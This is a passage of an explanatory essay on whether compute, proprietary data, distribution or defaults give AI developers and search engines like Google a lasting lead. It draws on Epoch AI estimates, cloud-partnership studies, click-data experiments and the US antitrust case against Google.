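These figures are weaker evidence about cause and effect than they look. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to answer customers' requests, so some of its spending was a result of its success. The ranking by compute also does not closely match the ranking by ability. Anthropic had about a third less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but in November 2026 its Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The corrected formula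 would not predict a clear winner between the two firms, because a third less compute raises the reducible loss by only about 7%. A better method or cleaner data could easily make up for that, but it is much harder to make up for having a tenth of the compute.

### Why better methods do not close a tenfold gap

A developer with a tenth of the compute might still catch up by inventing better methods. Epoch AI gives such developers some credit for this. Because they have less compute, they have a stronger reason to take risks on methods that save it, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has produced influential ones. Developers that spend far more on each training run have more to lose if an untested idea fails.

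But finding a good method also takes compute. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and researchers often find out only by training larger models. Experiments therefore take most of a developer's research compute, and a laboratory with more chips can test its ideas at a larger scale. Some inventions also save more compute as training runs grow, which helps the largest developers most. Epoch AI includes among these the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models.

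Richer laboratories can also pay for better researchers. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are about twice as high. Epoch AI notes that modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. These are only three examples, and both companies had excellent researchers as well as many chips, so the examples cannot separate the effect of talent from that of compute.

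Copying a method takes fewer resources than inventing one, and the reproductions of AlphaFold 2 and o1 show that it can be quick. But even a developer that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving its own models in the meantime. Published descriptions also leave out much of what makes a method work. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could just copy other developers' methods.

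Leading developers also copy by reading academic papers and studying open-weight models, and researchers move in both directions between rich and poor laboratories. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying favours poorer developers enough to offset a tenfold gap. Even allowing for distillation, it calls compute the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, but says that its evidence is limited and that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change this conclusion.

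The gap could also widen without anyone buying more chips. AI models increasingly help with AI research, and a developer with more compute can run more of them. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought this effect was noticeable but not yet large.

### Who owns the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic lead the field but rent virtually all of their computing capacity from cloud partners, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI also reports that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If compute decides who wins, these owners are in a strong position whichever startup builds the best model.

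In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. The resulting staff study, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes how much the startups depended on their investors. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. In return, the startups had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google.

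These deals carry less risk for a cloud company than an ordinary investment. One such company wrote internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the hardware to someone else or use it itself. The startups got discounts larger than some that cloud companies advertised, and OpenAI got exclusive use of a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for it. The cloud companies got shares in the startups or in their revenue, as well as technical and financial information about a potential competitor.

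Leaving a cloud provider is difficult. Amazon and Google offer their own AI chips only through their own clouds, so a startup that writes its software for those chips has to rewrite some of it to move. OpenAI agreed to move its work to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later.

Other startups had more trouble getting chips. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed many GPUs for short periods but could not sign long contracts. Another internal document included a complaint that scarce GPUs were going disproportionately to a few large customers with steep discounts. Developers reported waiting months that year, and one said access required an existing contract or payment in advance.

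The documents also contain evidence against the view that chips are enough. One cloud company, which had the data centres but lacked the know-how, described its partnership as a "bridge" while it learned to build advanced models of its own. Microsoft may have learned enough to do without OpenAI. Nadella said in 2023 that Microsoft had the people, compute, data and legal rights to continue the work if OpenAI disappeared.

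The startups have probably become less dependent on any one supplier since the FTC's study, which used documents from before October 2024. By September 2026, SpaceX was renting computing capacity to Anthropic and even to Google, which owns far more chips than almost anyone else.

### Renting, falling prices and DeepSeek

OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier on rented chips. A new developer could in principle do the same, since most of the world's AI compute probably serves purposes other than frontier models (Epoch AI, 2026). This weakens the idea that chips are physically too scarce for anyone else to compete. The remaining barrier is money. Frontier developers now plan deployments that cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's plans that raising money is unlikely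 to be the immediate limit, but Anthropic could show investors a leading model and fast-growing sales, which a newcomer would lack.

Compute therefore protects large firms against rivals that cannot raise such sums, but much less against rich companies. SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, for example, had more than 600,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Buying chips has its limits, though, since Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably performed poorly for the compute that went into them.

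Poorer developers might also pool chips scattered around the world. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes methods that cut the communication between chips by a factor of up to 500, which makes it possible to train over ordinary internet connections. Startups have used such methods to pretrain models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, but these models did worse on tests than others of their size. Pooling also doesn't reduce the compute a model needs, and the largest companies can use the same methods to link their own data centres.

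Falling computing prices help everyone, but they do not close the gap between a firm that can spend $40 billion and one that can spend $4 billion. The cost of computing was falling steeply in early 2026, but use was growing even faster, so total spending kept rising, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Rental prices for the newest chips have gone up in Sarı's index. Cheaper computing mainly lets a small developer build what the leaders could build a year or two ago, which may be enough for a firm that sells an applied product.

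DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, is a well-known challenge to the compute view. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about 4 × 10^24 FLOPs. Its estimate for OpenAI's o1, which R1 came close to on some tests, is 4 × 10^25, but that figure is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. The comparison suggests that a developer can approach a leading model with a tenth of the training compute. However, Epoch AI considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated, and the training figures leave out compute used for failed experiments and other research.

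R1 also came after OpenAI had shown that training a model to reason at length worked, so DeepSeek knew which direction to take. People who think compute decides who leads can accept that DeepSeek was ten times as efficient and still expect OpenAI to stay ahead, because OpenAI can adopt the more efficient methods and run them on more chips.

Their answer is about who builds the best model, but many customers do not need the best one. Epoch AI points out that several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, are Chinese. OpenRouter's users can switch models easily, and many choose a cheaper one from a developer with far less compute. These users are not typical, though, since most Claude users probably get it elsewhere.

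## The case that neither advantage lasts

One reason to doubt that any lead in data or compute lasts is that some customers settle for a cheaper model. People who hold this view give four separate reasons: the cost of matching a result falls quickly, extra data becomes less valuable to the firm collecting it, data helps only with the task it came from, and free models erase the leaders' advantage. Some of these could be right and others wrong. For example, chips might get cheap while a hospital's patient records remain inaccessible.

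### Costs that fall each year

Merity (2018), in *The compute and data moats are dead*, offered a rule of thumb that work which needs a cluster one year needs only a consumer machine the next. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to teach a system to recognise cats, and a year later three servers with a total of 12 gaming GPUs were enough. Merity's other example was architecture search, in which a program tries out many neural-network designs to find a good one. It first took at least 32,400 GPU hours, but just over a year later researchers did it in under 16 hours on one consumer graphics card. Merity admitted that the rule was too optimistic, but thought it less wrong than assuming that computing requirements stay the same.

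He had learned this from experience. The first architecture-search paper beat his best results in language modelling, and he spent months trying to reproduce it, going from one GPU to 40, before he gave up on the field. As a parting gift, he decided to improve a tutorial program for beginners, allowing himself only changes that ran fast on any GPU. He removed some unnecessary complexity, and within hours the program, running on a single modest GPU, beat all earlier work. A team at DeepMind and Oxford independently found many of the same ways to save compute.

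Merity thought data barriers were falling too, because models that first learn from unlabelled text need fewer labelled examples. He was right about labels, but the method that reduced the need for them greatly increased the need for compute. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) gives estimated training costs of $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, $4–5 million for GPT-3 in 2020, $60–100 million for GPT-4 in 2023 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in 2025. That is more than a ten-thousandfold rise in six years, in the field where Merity had succeeded with one GPU. Hobbyists first ran a capable language model on a laptop in March 2023, and a large company had trained it.

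The case that neither advantage lasts is much stronger for old results than for new ones. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of using a model as good as the best of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold. Yet the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant, which suggests that many switched to better models as the old ones got cheaper.

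Grogan still concludes that expensive pretraining gives no lasting advantage. He compares the reported cost of DeepSeek's R1, under $6 million, with a 2024 forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a training run would cost $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026. The comparison is unfair because Amodei forecast the cost of the most capable models of those years, while R1 was catching up with OpenAI's 2024 model o1.

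### Data that is worth less as it accumulates

*The Empty Promise of Data Moats* (Casado and Lauten, 2019) argues that the data feedback loop, which many investors liked because it resembled a network effect, is usually a scale effect instead. A telephone network gets more valuable with each subscriber because subscribers call one another. Netflix's viewers don't interact, and a new viewer only adds a little evidence about who likes what. A factory's cost per unit falls as it spreads its fixed costs over more units, but Casado and Lauten think a firm collecting data often pays more for each successive useful example and gains less from it.

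Their main example was a chatbot that answers customers' questions. A first batch of old transcripts covers simple questions such as "Where is my package?" Most other questions are messier, and many come up only once. In a study by Arun Chaganty of Eloquent Labs, the first 20% of the effort covered about 20% of the questions. After that, each question cost more to collect and clean, and coverage levelled off at 40%. Data also goes out of date as streets and customers' attitudes change, and a bigger collection takes more work to keep current.

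A rival therefore needs only enough data to get started, which it might get by crawling the web, trading with early customers or generating synthetic data. Casado and Lauten describe an unnamed startup with a few engineers that trained on synthetic data and beat two huge incumbents with decades of records. They add that neither incumbent's data suited the problem, so the example is better evidence that a firm can own the wrong data than that the right data doesn't help.

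They also acknowledge exceptions, such as the credit bureaus Equifax and Experian, which have dominated their markets for decades with proprietary data. A firm is in a strong position when few data sources exist, or when the sources will deal with only one supplier, as is often the case with government agencies.

Casado later said in From the New World's *Why You're Wrong About AI Data* that the next piece of data is worth less to the leader than to a challenger. This fits the learning curve, on which, with an exponent of 0.3, one more example reduces the error about 20 times as much for a firm with a tenth of the leader's data. But the leader's error is still lower, and if the leader has more users, it also collects more new examples. The challenger catches up only if the curve flattens completely or customers stop noticing the difference.

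A later test comes from Intercom, which sells an automated customer support agent called Fin. The share of problems Fin resolves rose from 30% to nearly 70%, according to Chain of Thought, a podcast that interviewed Intercom's AI chief. Most of the gain came from the systems around the main model, such as better ways of finding the relevant help page. In March 2026 Intercom replaced the main model with its own, trained on its support conversations. VentureBeat reports that the new model resolved 73.1% of problems, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

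The 40% limit evidently came from the methods of the time, since general models went far past it without Intercom's records, though resolving a problem is not quite the same as covering a type of question. Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* reports that using the records then removed about 7% of the remaining failures, and 22% at one large gaming customer. Intercom calls this a flywheel and expects at least a year's lead over its competitors. These are the company's own figures, and even if they are right, a year is a short time for an advantage to last.

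### Google's data and everyone else's

In *Does AI make strong tech companies stronger?* (2018), Evans focused more on what a firm's data is good for than on how much of it the firm has. Evans, who then worked at the same venture capital firm as Casado, pointed out that a firm can't use records from gas turbines to catch credit-card fraud, or web searches to predict which turbine will fail. With more data, "Google gets better at being Google", and General Electric gets better at looking after turbines. He expected machine learning to spread as databases had. Walmart once gained from managing its stock with databases, but using them would not set a new retailer apart.

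The largest firm in each industry might still be protected by its own data. Evans argued that this depends on how much data the product needs and who else can get it. A maker of very large vehicles needed many examples to train a flat-tyre detector, but its competitors could easily collect the same kind. Everlaw, a legal software company that his firm had invested in, could find anxious emails in a lawsuit without training on data from that lawsuit. But General Electric would never give Rolls-Royce its engine records, so those might stay valuable.

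Evans also wrote that each machine-learning system could do only one thing, though he warned that research might change this. Research has since produced general-purpose models, so a firm that trains a better one improves at many tasks at once. His point that data from one task is not much use for another has held up better, and Google's decision not to pretrain Gemini on its search records is consistent with it.

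He now reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. In an interview summarised by Farnam Street, he says that language models need vast amounts of general text, which anyone can get. Evans's *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026) calls proprietary data the "dark matter of AI", because nobody knows how much it might matter. Models have not seen the millions of spreadsheets inside investment banks, for example. All the large developers can sometimes buy such data or pay people to make it, which keeps them level with one another but doesn't help a small developer that can't afford it.

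### The leaked Google memo

In May 2023, *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) published an internal Google document that somebody had posted on a public chat server. The document gave only the opinion of one employee, whom Fortune (2023) identified as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. He thought Google and OpenAI were both losing to open-source developers. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with him.

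Meta had announced its LLaMA language models that February, and someone leaked their parameters about a week later. Within weeks, hobbyists and universities were adapting them on ordinary computers. Many used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction to them. Instead of adjusting all 16 million entries in a 4,000 by 4,000 table, a developer might train two smaller tables, 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000, and multiply them to get the correction. The two tables have 64,000 entries in total, 250 times fewer. Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. He argued that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

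The $100 covered only the adaptation. Meta had already paid to train the underlying model, and Vicuna, one of Sernau's examples, was also trained on conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online. His evidence of equal quality was also thin. GPT-4 graded Vicuna's answers, a method he called suspect. People who compared another model, Koala, with ChatGPT preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time, but they chose ChatGPT slightly more often than Koala.

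Customers have also kept paying for closed models. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet their share of the tokens processed on OpenRouter never reached 30%. That share grew until August 2025 and then fell. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same service, found almost no relation between a model's price and how much people used it. It suggests that people use closed models for valuable work and open ones for large volumes of lower-value work. Sernau thought Meta was the one clear winner, since outsiders were improving its models for free, but Meta has since abandoned Llama.

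He was right about narrow tasks. According to Chain of Thought, Intercom was spending $250,000 a month on GPT to summarise conversations. It switched to an adapted open model with 14 billion parameters and saved nearly all of that.

Turnover among the leading models also fits his view that no single model stays ahead. On OpenRouter, the leading model typically stayed in front for a few months in 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point that year. But all three are rich companies, so this turnover does not show that a poorer developer could also take the lead.

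### Distribution, defaults, integration and speed

If neither data nor compute protects a firm, something else has to explain why some firms stay ahead for decades. In a reply to the memo, the Stanford research group Hazy Research (2023) argued that technical advantages were eroding but business advantages would last. The post's author used ChatGPT regularly but still knew few people who used Bing.

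Evans's main candidate for a lasting advantage is distribution. By his count, about half a dozen organisations have frontier models of roughly equal ability and overtake one another every few weeks. Typical users cannot tell the products apart, so they use the one they know or already have in front of them. Gemini and Meta AI were gaining users fast in early 2026, even though many people in the industry considered Meta's latest model a fiasco. ChatGPT had 800–900 million weekly users, but only 5% paid, and 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. Evans mentions a common comparison with Netscape, whose web browser lost to Microsoft's after Microsoft used its existing reach to promote it. Search engines pay to be the default on phones and browsers for much the same reason.

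Distribution cannot be the whole explanation. Evans wrote that consumers had barely heard of Anthropic. Yet Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack* (July 2026), describe explosive growth in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Programmers can check whether code works, so they may care more about the model and less about the brand.

Evans also thinks compute matters. He thinks developers may need to spend a couple of hundred billion dollars a year on infrastructure, and that costs could rise until only a handful of firms remain, as happened with airliners and advanced chips. But he doubts that the spending buys more than "a seat at that table". On this view, compute may determine which firms can compete but not which of them wins. That distinction hardly matters to a startup that can't afford to compete. Evans notes in *Ways to think about token pricing* (July 2026) that Mark Zuckerberg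 and Elon Musk had returned to the leaderboards within six months. That shows that a lead can vanish quickly, but both men could pay for enormous numbers of chips.

Narayanan and Kapur expect competition between models to become even harsher. When firms sell the same thing at similar cost and customers can switch freely, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price barely covers the cost of one more unit, a result economists call the Bertrand paradox. Narayanan and Kapur think model developers will escape it by selling products built into customers' businesses. An AI system that has accumulated a company's documents, working methods and conversation history is hard to replace, even if the model inside it is easy to swap. Microsoft and Google can also bundle AI into office software that companies already pay for, so that it seems free.

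The history that an AI system accumulates about one company is a data advantage, a case of within-user learning. It would help win new customers only if companies let developers train on their records, which they have so far been reluctant to do. Costa (2026), in *The Deployment Wall*, claims that integration, security and staff training now decide whether a company benefits from AI at all. Costa works for a company that sells such services, and some of the paper's figures are illustrations rather than measurements.

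Customers may be less willing to switch than this theory assumes. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most of the others did over 90% of their work with one. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly took customers from older versions of Sonnet. Either these customers think the models differ, or switching is harder than it seems, and usage records alone can't show which.

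The remaining advantage is speed. Evans thinks that a developer without any other protection has only "execution, every single day", which he considers an aspiration, not a strategy. For example, Evans (2026) notes in *12 July 2026* that Anthropic got attention for CoWork, a tool for office tasks, and OpenAI soon launched something very similar. A firm that depends on speed has to get ahead again every few months, and having more chips makes that easier.

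## Does more user data keep improving a search engine?

Google has led web search for more than 15 years, far longer than a firm could stay ahead just by moving faster than its rivals. People who think proprietary data is the deciding advantage attribute this lead to Google's data on what users search for and click on. Google says it leads because it built a better product. It is also possible that most people use whatever search engine came with their phone or browser.

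To separate these explanations, researchers need to know how a search engine's results change with the amount of click-and-query data it has. Search companies rarely let outsiders see such data, but three teams have had access to some, each through a competitor of Google.

### How a search engine learns from clicks

A search engine builds an index, or directory, of web pages by following links. When someone types a query, the engine picks out pages that might fit and ranks them. It also keeps query logs, which record the pages that earlier users chose after typing the same words, and it can move the most popular choices up the list.

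*How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which a search engine ranks results for a new query using clicks from three similar earlier queries. Users who typed those queries clicked on web page 2 six times, page 1 five times, and pages 3 and 4 twice each, so the engine lists page 2 first and page 1 second. An engine with fewer users might have recorded no clicks on pages 3 and 4, and too few on pages 1 and 2 to tell which is better.

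A search engine can learn from similar queries as well as identical ones. For example, if someone searches for "Lady Gaga best hits", the engine can use clicks from people who searched for "Lady Gaga best songs".

Clicks are imperfect evidence, because people are more likely to click on results near the top. Google therefore also records how long a user hovers over a result and how quickly they come back from a page.

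### Why rare queries matter most

Click data is almost useless for the easiest queries, because any search engine can send a person who types "Facebook" to facebook.com. Unusual queries are harder, and an engine may have few or no clicks for them.

These are a large part of all searches. Klein and colleagues studied a week of searches in April 2020 by German users whose browsers sent data to Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, and sorted the queries by how often people had typed them.

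| Queries, from most to least popular | Average searches per query in the week | Share of all searches |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Bottom 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

The two least popular groups made up 74% of searches. That figure probably overstates the share of searches that are rare, because a query that appears once a week among Cliqz's users may be common on Google. In the much larger log of Microsoft's Bing, 38.7% of searches over 12 months were for queries that people had typed fewer than 100 times, according to *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026). The more searches an engine handles, the smaller the share that are rare in its log, which is the advantage that Google's rivals complain about.

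Of 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into Google or Bing over seven days, 93% appeared only on Google and 4% only on Bing. A policy manager at DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine that wants Google's data, cited these figures from the American antitrust trial in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026). The gap looks enormous partly because they count each phrase once, whether one person typed it or 10,000 did. An engine with far more users will be the only one to see most one-off phrases, and many of those are variants of phrases that Bing already has.

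### Following new queries as clicks accumulate

Popular queries get better results than rare ones, but they may just be easier, so this doesn't prove that more data improves results. *Scale Effects in Web Search*, by He, Kannan and colleagues, addressed this by following the same queries over time. Most of the team worked at Microsoft.

One study used browser logs covering more than 500 billion searches on two large search engines. It selected queries that had fewer than 200 clicks in the first three months of a year but ended the year with between 1,000 and 2,000, which left about 8,000 queries on one engine and 10,000 on the other. It then measured the click-through rate, the share of searches that led to a click, after each additional hundred clicks.

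The rate rose by about two percentage points per thousand clicks on both engines, from about 67% on one and 71% on the other. The margin of error ran from one point to three. About 98% of clicks went to pages the engine already knew, so the rate rose because the engine got better at putting the right page at the top, not because better pages appeared on the web.

The most popular queries had click-through rates about 20 percentage points higher than the least popular. He and colleagues attributed most of this difference to popular queries being easier, since learning seemed to slow after about 1,000 clicks.

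The paper cautions against dismissing a two-point difference as small. Suppose a newcomer with no click data could reach 60% using standard methods, while the established engines get 70%. The engines then compete within a ten-point range, and two or three points are 20–30% of it.

They also measured how much an engine can learn from related queries. They linked 4.8 billion different queries to the 3.3 billion pages that people had clicked on, and grouped pages that people reached from similar queries. A set of 1.1 billion rare queries contained only about a tenth as many distinct intentions. This helps a small engine, because it doesn't need to have seen the exact words before. It also helps a large engine, because with more clicks the engine finds more links between queries and can connect more of its rare queries to common ones.

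### The Cliqz experiment

He and colleagues wrote that the ideal experiment would hold the query fixed and vary the amount of past data. Klein and colleagues ran a close version of it. They drew 1,000 queries from each of the five popularity groups in the table and had Cliqz produce results for all 5,000 at twelve levels of data, from 100% of its click counts down to 0.1%. The ranking algorithm stayed the same.

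For comparison, the researchers collected Google's and Bing's results for the same queries. People recruited online and two research assistants rated the top five results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which engine had produced them. They rated Google best overall, Bing second and Cliqz well behind.

For queries in the three most popular groups, Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's, and Cliqz needed only a fifth of its data to reach that quality. For the two rarest groups, Cliqz did much worse than Google and Bing, and its results kept improving as it used more data, up to all it had. Klein and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted how many of Cliqz's top five results matched Google's instead of using the ratings.

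This is the best direct evidence that click data improves search results, but the method probably exaggerates the effect for rare queries. To simulate having half the data, the researchers halved each click count and rounded down, so a page with one click was left with none. In their four-page example, "half the data" leaves 4 of the original 15 clicks, while an engine with half as many users would have kept seven or eight. Most click counts for rare queries are small, so those queries lost more data than the labels on their curve suggest. Cliqz also did not retrain its algorithm for each amount of data, and an engine built for little data might rely more on the text of pages.

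The comparison with Google does not depend on the rounding, but it has a different weakness. A small engine may also have a smaller index, and it is most likely to have missed the pages that answer unusual queries.

The experiment also cannot show what would happen to an engine that already has far more data than Cliqz had.

### What Google's data would do for Bing

Allcott and colleagues had that kind of evidence. They sampled 43,991 queries for which Bing had no record between January 2021 and January 2022 and followed each one for the next year. They measured the probability that a user clicks on the top result.

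People who type a new query early may differ from those who type it later. For a query about a news event, the first users want the story, while later ones may only want to check a date and not click at all. To avoid mistaking this for a change in search quality, the team used only the part of the click-through rate that depended on which page Bing put first. They assumed that more search data can raise clicks only by changing the results and their order.

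They fitted this formula:

click-through rate = α + β × (n^(1−θ) − 1) / (1−θ)

Here n is the number of earlier searches for the query, α is the rate when Bing has almost no data, and β is 0.0056. The exponent θ sets how quickly the returns diminish. At θ = 0 each search would add the same amount to the rate, and at θ = 1 each tenfold increase in searches would add the same amount. The estimate is 0.95, so the rate rises by roughly the same number of points with every tenfold increase. The table shows this rise, calculated from the published constants.

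| Increase in earlier searches for a query | Gain in click-through rate (percentage points) | Extra searches needed for each point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1.4 | about 7 |
| 10 to 100 | 1.6 | about 58 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 1.8 | about 510 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 2.0 | about 4,500 |

The gain from 100 to 1,000 searches is close to the two points that He and colleagues found, even though the two teams defined clicks differently. The curve never becomes flat, but gaining one point takes seven more searches for a new query and thousands more for a popular one.

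Allcott and colleagues estimate that Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%, or about one extra click on the top result per 77 searches. They consider this the most speculative part of their work. It relies on queries that were new to Bing, and few of those became popular enough to show what happens at high volumes. The main estimate also leaves out learning from related queries, although including it gave similar results.

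### Why people stay with Google

Better results help a search engine win users only if people notice them. To study this, the same team recruited 2,354 American desktop users through an online survey panel and tracked their searches with a browser extension. Of these users, 96% did most of their searching on Google.

The researchers asked one group to choose a search engine and helped them set it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group moved to Bing. The researchers offered others money, mostly $10, to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again without payment. At $10, 58% of Google users accepted, and a third of those chose to stay with Bing. Two-thirds of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

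A third group got $10 to switch to Bing for two days, with no reminder to switch back. After two months, 46% of those who accepted were still using it. Some had come to prefer Bing, but 42% of those who stayed said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered.

The team then used these results to build a model of a market with only two search engines, Google and Bing, and simulated various changes to it. The simulation results below include the data feedback loop.

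| Simulated change | Google's share of US desktop search |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| Bing gets Google's click-and-query data | 88.9% |
| Chrome users must pick a search engine | 87.6% |
| Everyone knows how good each engine is | 79.7% |
| The same, and nobody is inattentive or finds it costly to switch | 75.7% |
| Bing is the default everywhere for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% |
| Bing is the permanent default everywhere | 50.0% |

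About 13 percentage points of Google's share come from people who underestimate Bing or, less often, are inattentive. The other 76 points come from people who would choose Google even if they knew both engines well. Defaults matter mainly because people who never leave Google don't find out what Bing is like. Making Bing the permanent default would shift the most users, but it would leave them worse off by an estimated $73 a year each on average, because many would be stuck with an engine they like less.

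Giving Bing Google's data barely changes anything in this model, because the data improves Bing only slightly, most Google users never see the improvement, and people in the experiment did not react much to quality. The browser extension reversed the order of Bing's unpaid results for some participants. They noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 points, which could be chance. The true effect might be as large as nine points. Even with the strongest reaction the data allowed, data sharing had much less effect than removing inattention and misperceptions. The feedback loop added only about 1% to the effect of the other changes.

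The model leaves out slower effects. Klein and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work by Schottmüller and Jens Prüfer, one of their own team, in which user data lowers the cost of improving a product. A small search company with a good idea would expect the leader to copy it at lower cost, so investors might never fund the idea. Data could then protect Google even if it has only a small effect on this year's search results.

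### Why the studies disagree

Klein and colleagues conclude that data explains much of the difference in quality between search engines, and they suggest requiring large firms to share it. Allcott and colleagues expect sharing to do little. They disagree mainly because they studied rivals of different sizes. The first group studied Cliqz, a tiny entrant, and the second studied Bing, the second-largest engine. If every tenfold increase in data is worth about the same, Google's data is worth about three times as much to a firm with a thousandth of it as to a firm with a tenth.

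The studies also measured different things. Cliqz's raters judged whole lists of results and reported separately on rare queries. Allcott and colleagues averaged over all queries, including many easy ones that any engine answers well. A person may also click on the top result even when a better page is missing from the list. Klein and colleagues studied only quality, while Allcott and colleagues also studied whether better quality would attract users.

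Companies with a stake in the results supplied data to all three teams. Microsoft had told European regulators that new search engines are kept out by the need for large amounts of data. It employed most of He's team and gave Allcott's team its logs. Three of the five economists on Allcott's team had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, had done litigation consulting for Google. Germany's finance ministry funded the Cliqz study, and Cliqz, which would have gained from data sharing, ran the tests. Shortly afterwards, Cliqz announced that it was closing. Microsoft would benefit from evidence that Google's data is indispensable, so bias is a less likely explanation for the small effects in Microsoft's logs than it would be for large ones.

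### United States v. Google

American courts considered the question of data in a case about contracts. For more than a decade, Google paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it the default search engine. In August 2024, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. Google handled 80% of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90% by 2020, when Bing handled about 6%.

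The judge, Amit Mehta, saw data as the link between the contracts and the monopoly. Mehta (2025) later wrote that the contracts kept rivals from building up "scale", meaning queries and the data that comes with them. By the court's count, Google receives nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined. In this account, data matters a great deal, but a firm can get it by buying distribution.

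The court attributed Google's success to more than data. It also found that Google had hired thousands of skilled engineers and had seen earlier than Microsoft that search would move to phones.

In his September 2025 remedies ruling, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or Android operating system, but he ordered it to share data with "qualified competitors" at marginal cost, meaning what it costs Google to supply the data. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Court issues remedies ruling in United States v. Google search case*, the order covers parts of the search index and user-interaction data but not Google's advertising data.

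The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) entered the final judgment on 5 December 2025. Most of it took effect on 3 February 2026 and lasts six years. According to PPC Land, Google must hand over its index once and user-interaction data repeatedly. It must also supply competitors with search results and text advertisements for five years. The data used to train the RankEmbed ranking model was one of the most disputed items.

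Including the index makes sense because click data is of little use to a firm with no pages to rank. Google says the technical infrastructure for its index alone cost billions of dollars. A newcomer therefore needs money and computing capacity as well as clicks.

Google appealed in January 2026 and filed its main brief on 22 May. It accepts most of the court's findings of fact and argues that they show it won by being better. Two of its examples are about defaults. Windows computers come with Microsoft's Edge browser, which uses Bing, but Google has 80% of searches on Windows because so many people download Chrome. When Mozilla made Yahoo the default in its Firefox browser in 2014, users moved away and Mozilla eventually went back to Google.

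Both examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Yahoo responded to falling traffic by showing more advertisements, so Firefox users were rejecting a product that was also getting worse. On Windows, the people who download Chrome are those who care enough to do it. Allcott and colleagues put Google's share among Edge users at only 22%, and estimate that it would rise to 34% if those users paid attention and knew both engines.

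The court left open how much of Google's position came from the contracts and how much from its lawful advantages. In its complaint about the remedies, Google says the judge never measured this. It also objects to sharing data with generative AI companies, whose products did not exist during the period the case covered.

The order remains in force. The judge refused to pause the data sharing during the appeal, saying it was too early for a pause because nobody had yet settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies would qualify. In late October 2026, Google told the trial court that the government's proposed measures went further than the order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

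The government has appealed too, asking the higher court to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states in the case want a ban on paying for default status. Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If the appeals court sides with the government, its ruling will target the defaults, which Allcott and colleagues found more important than the data.

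### Data sharing in Europe

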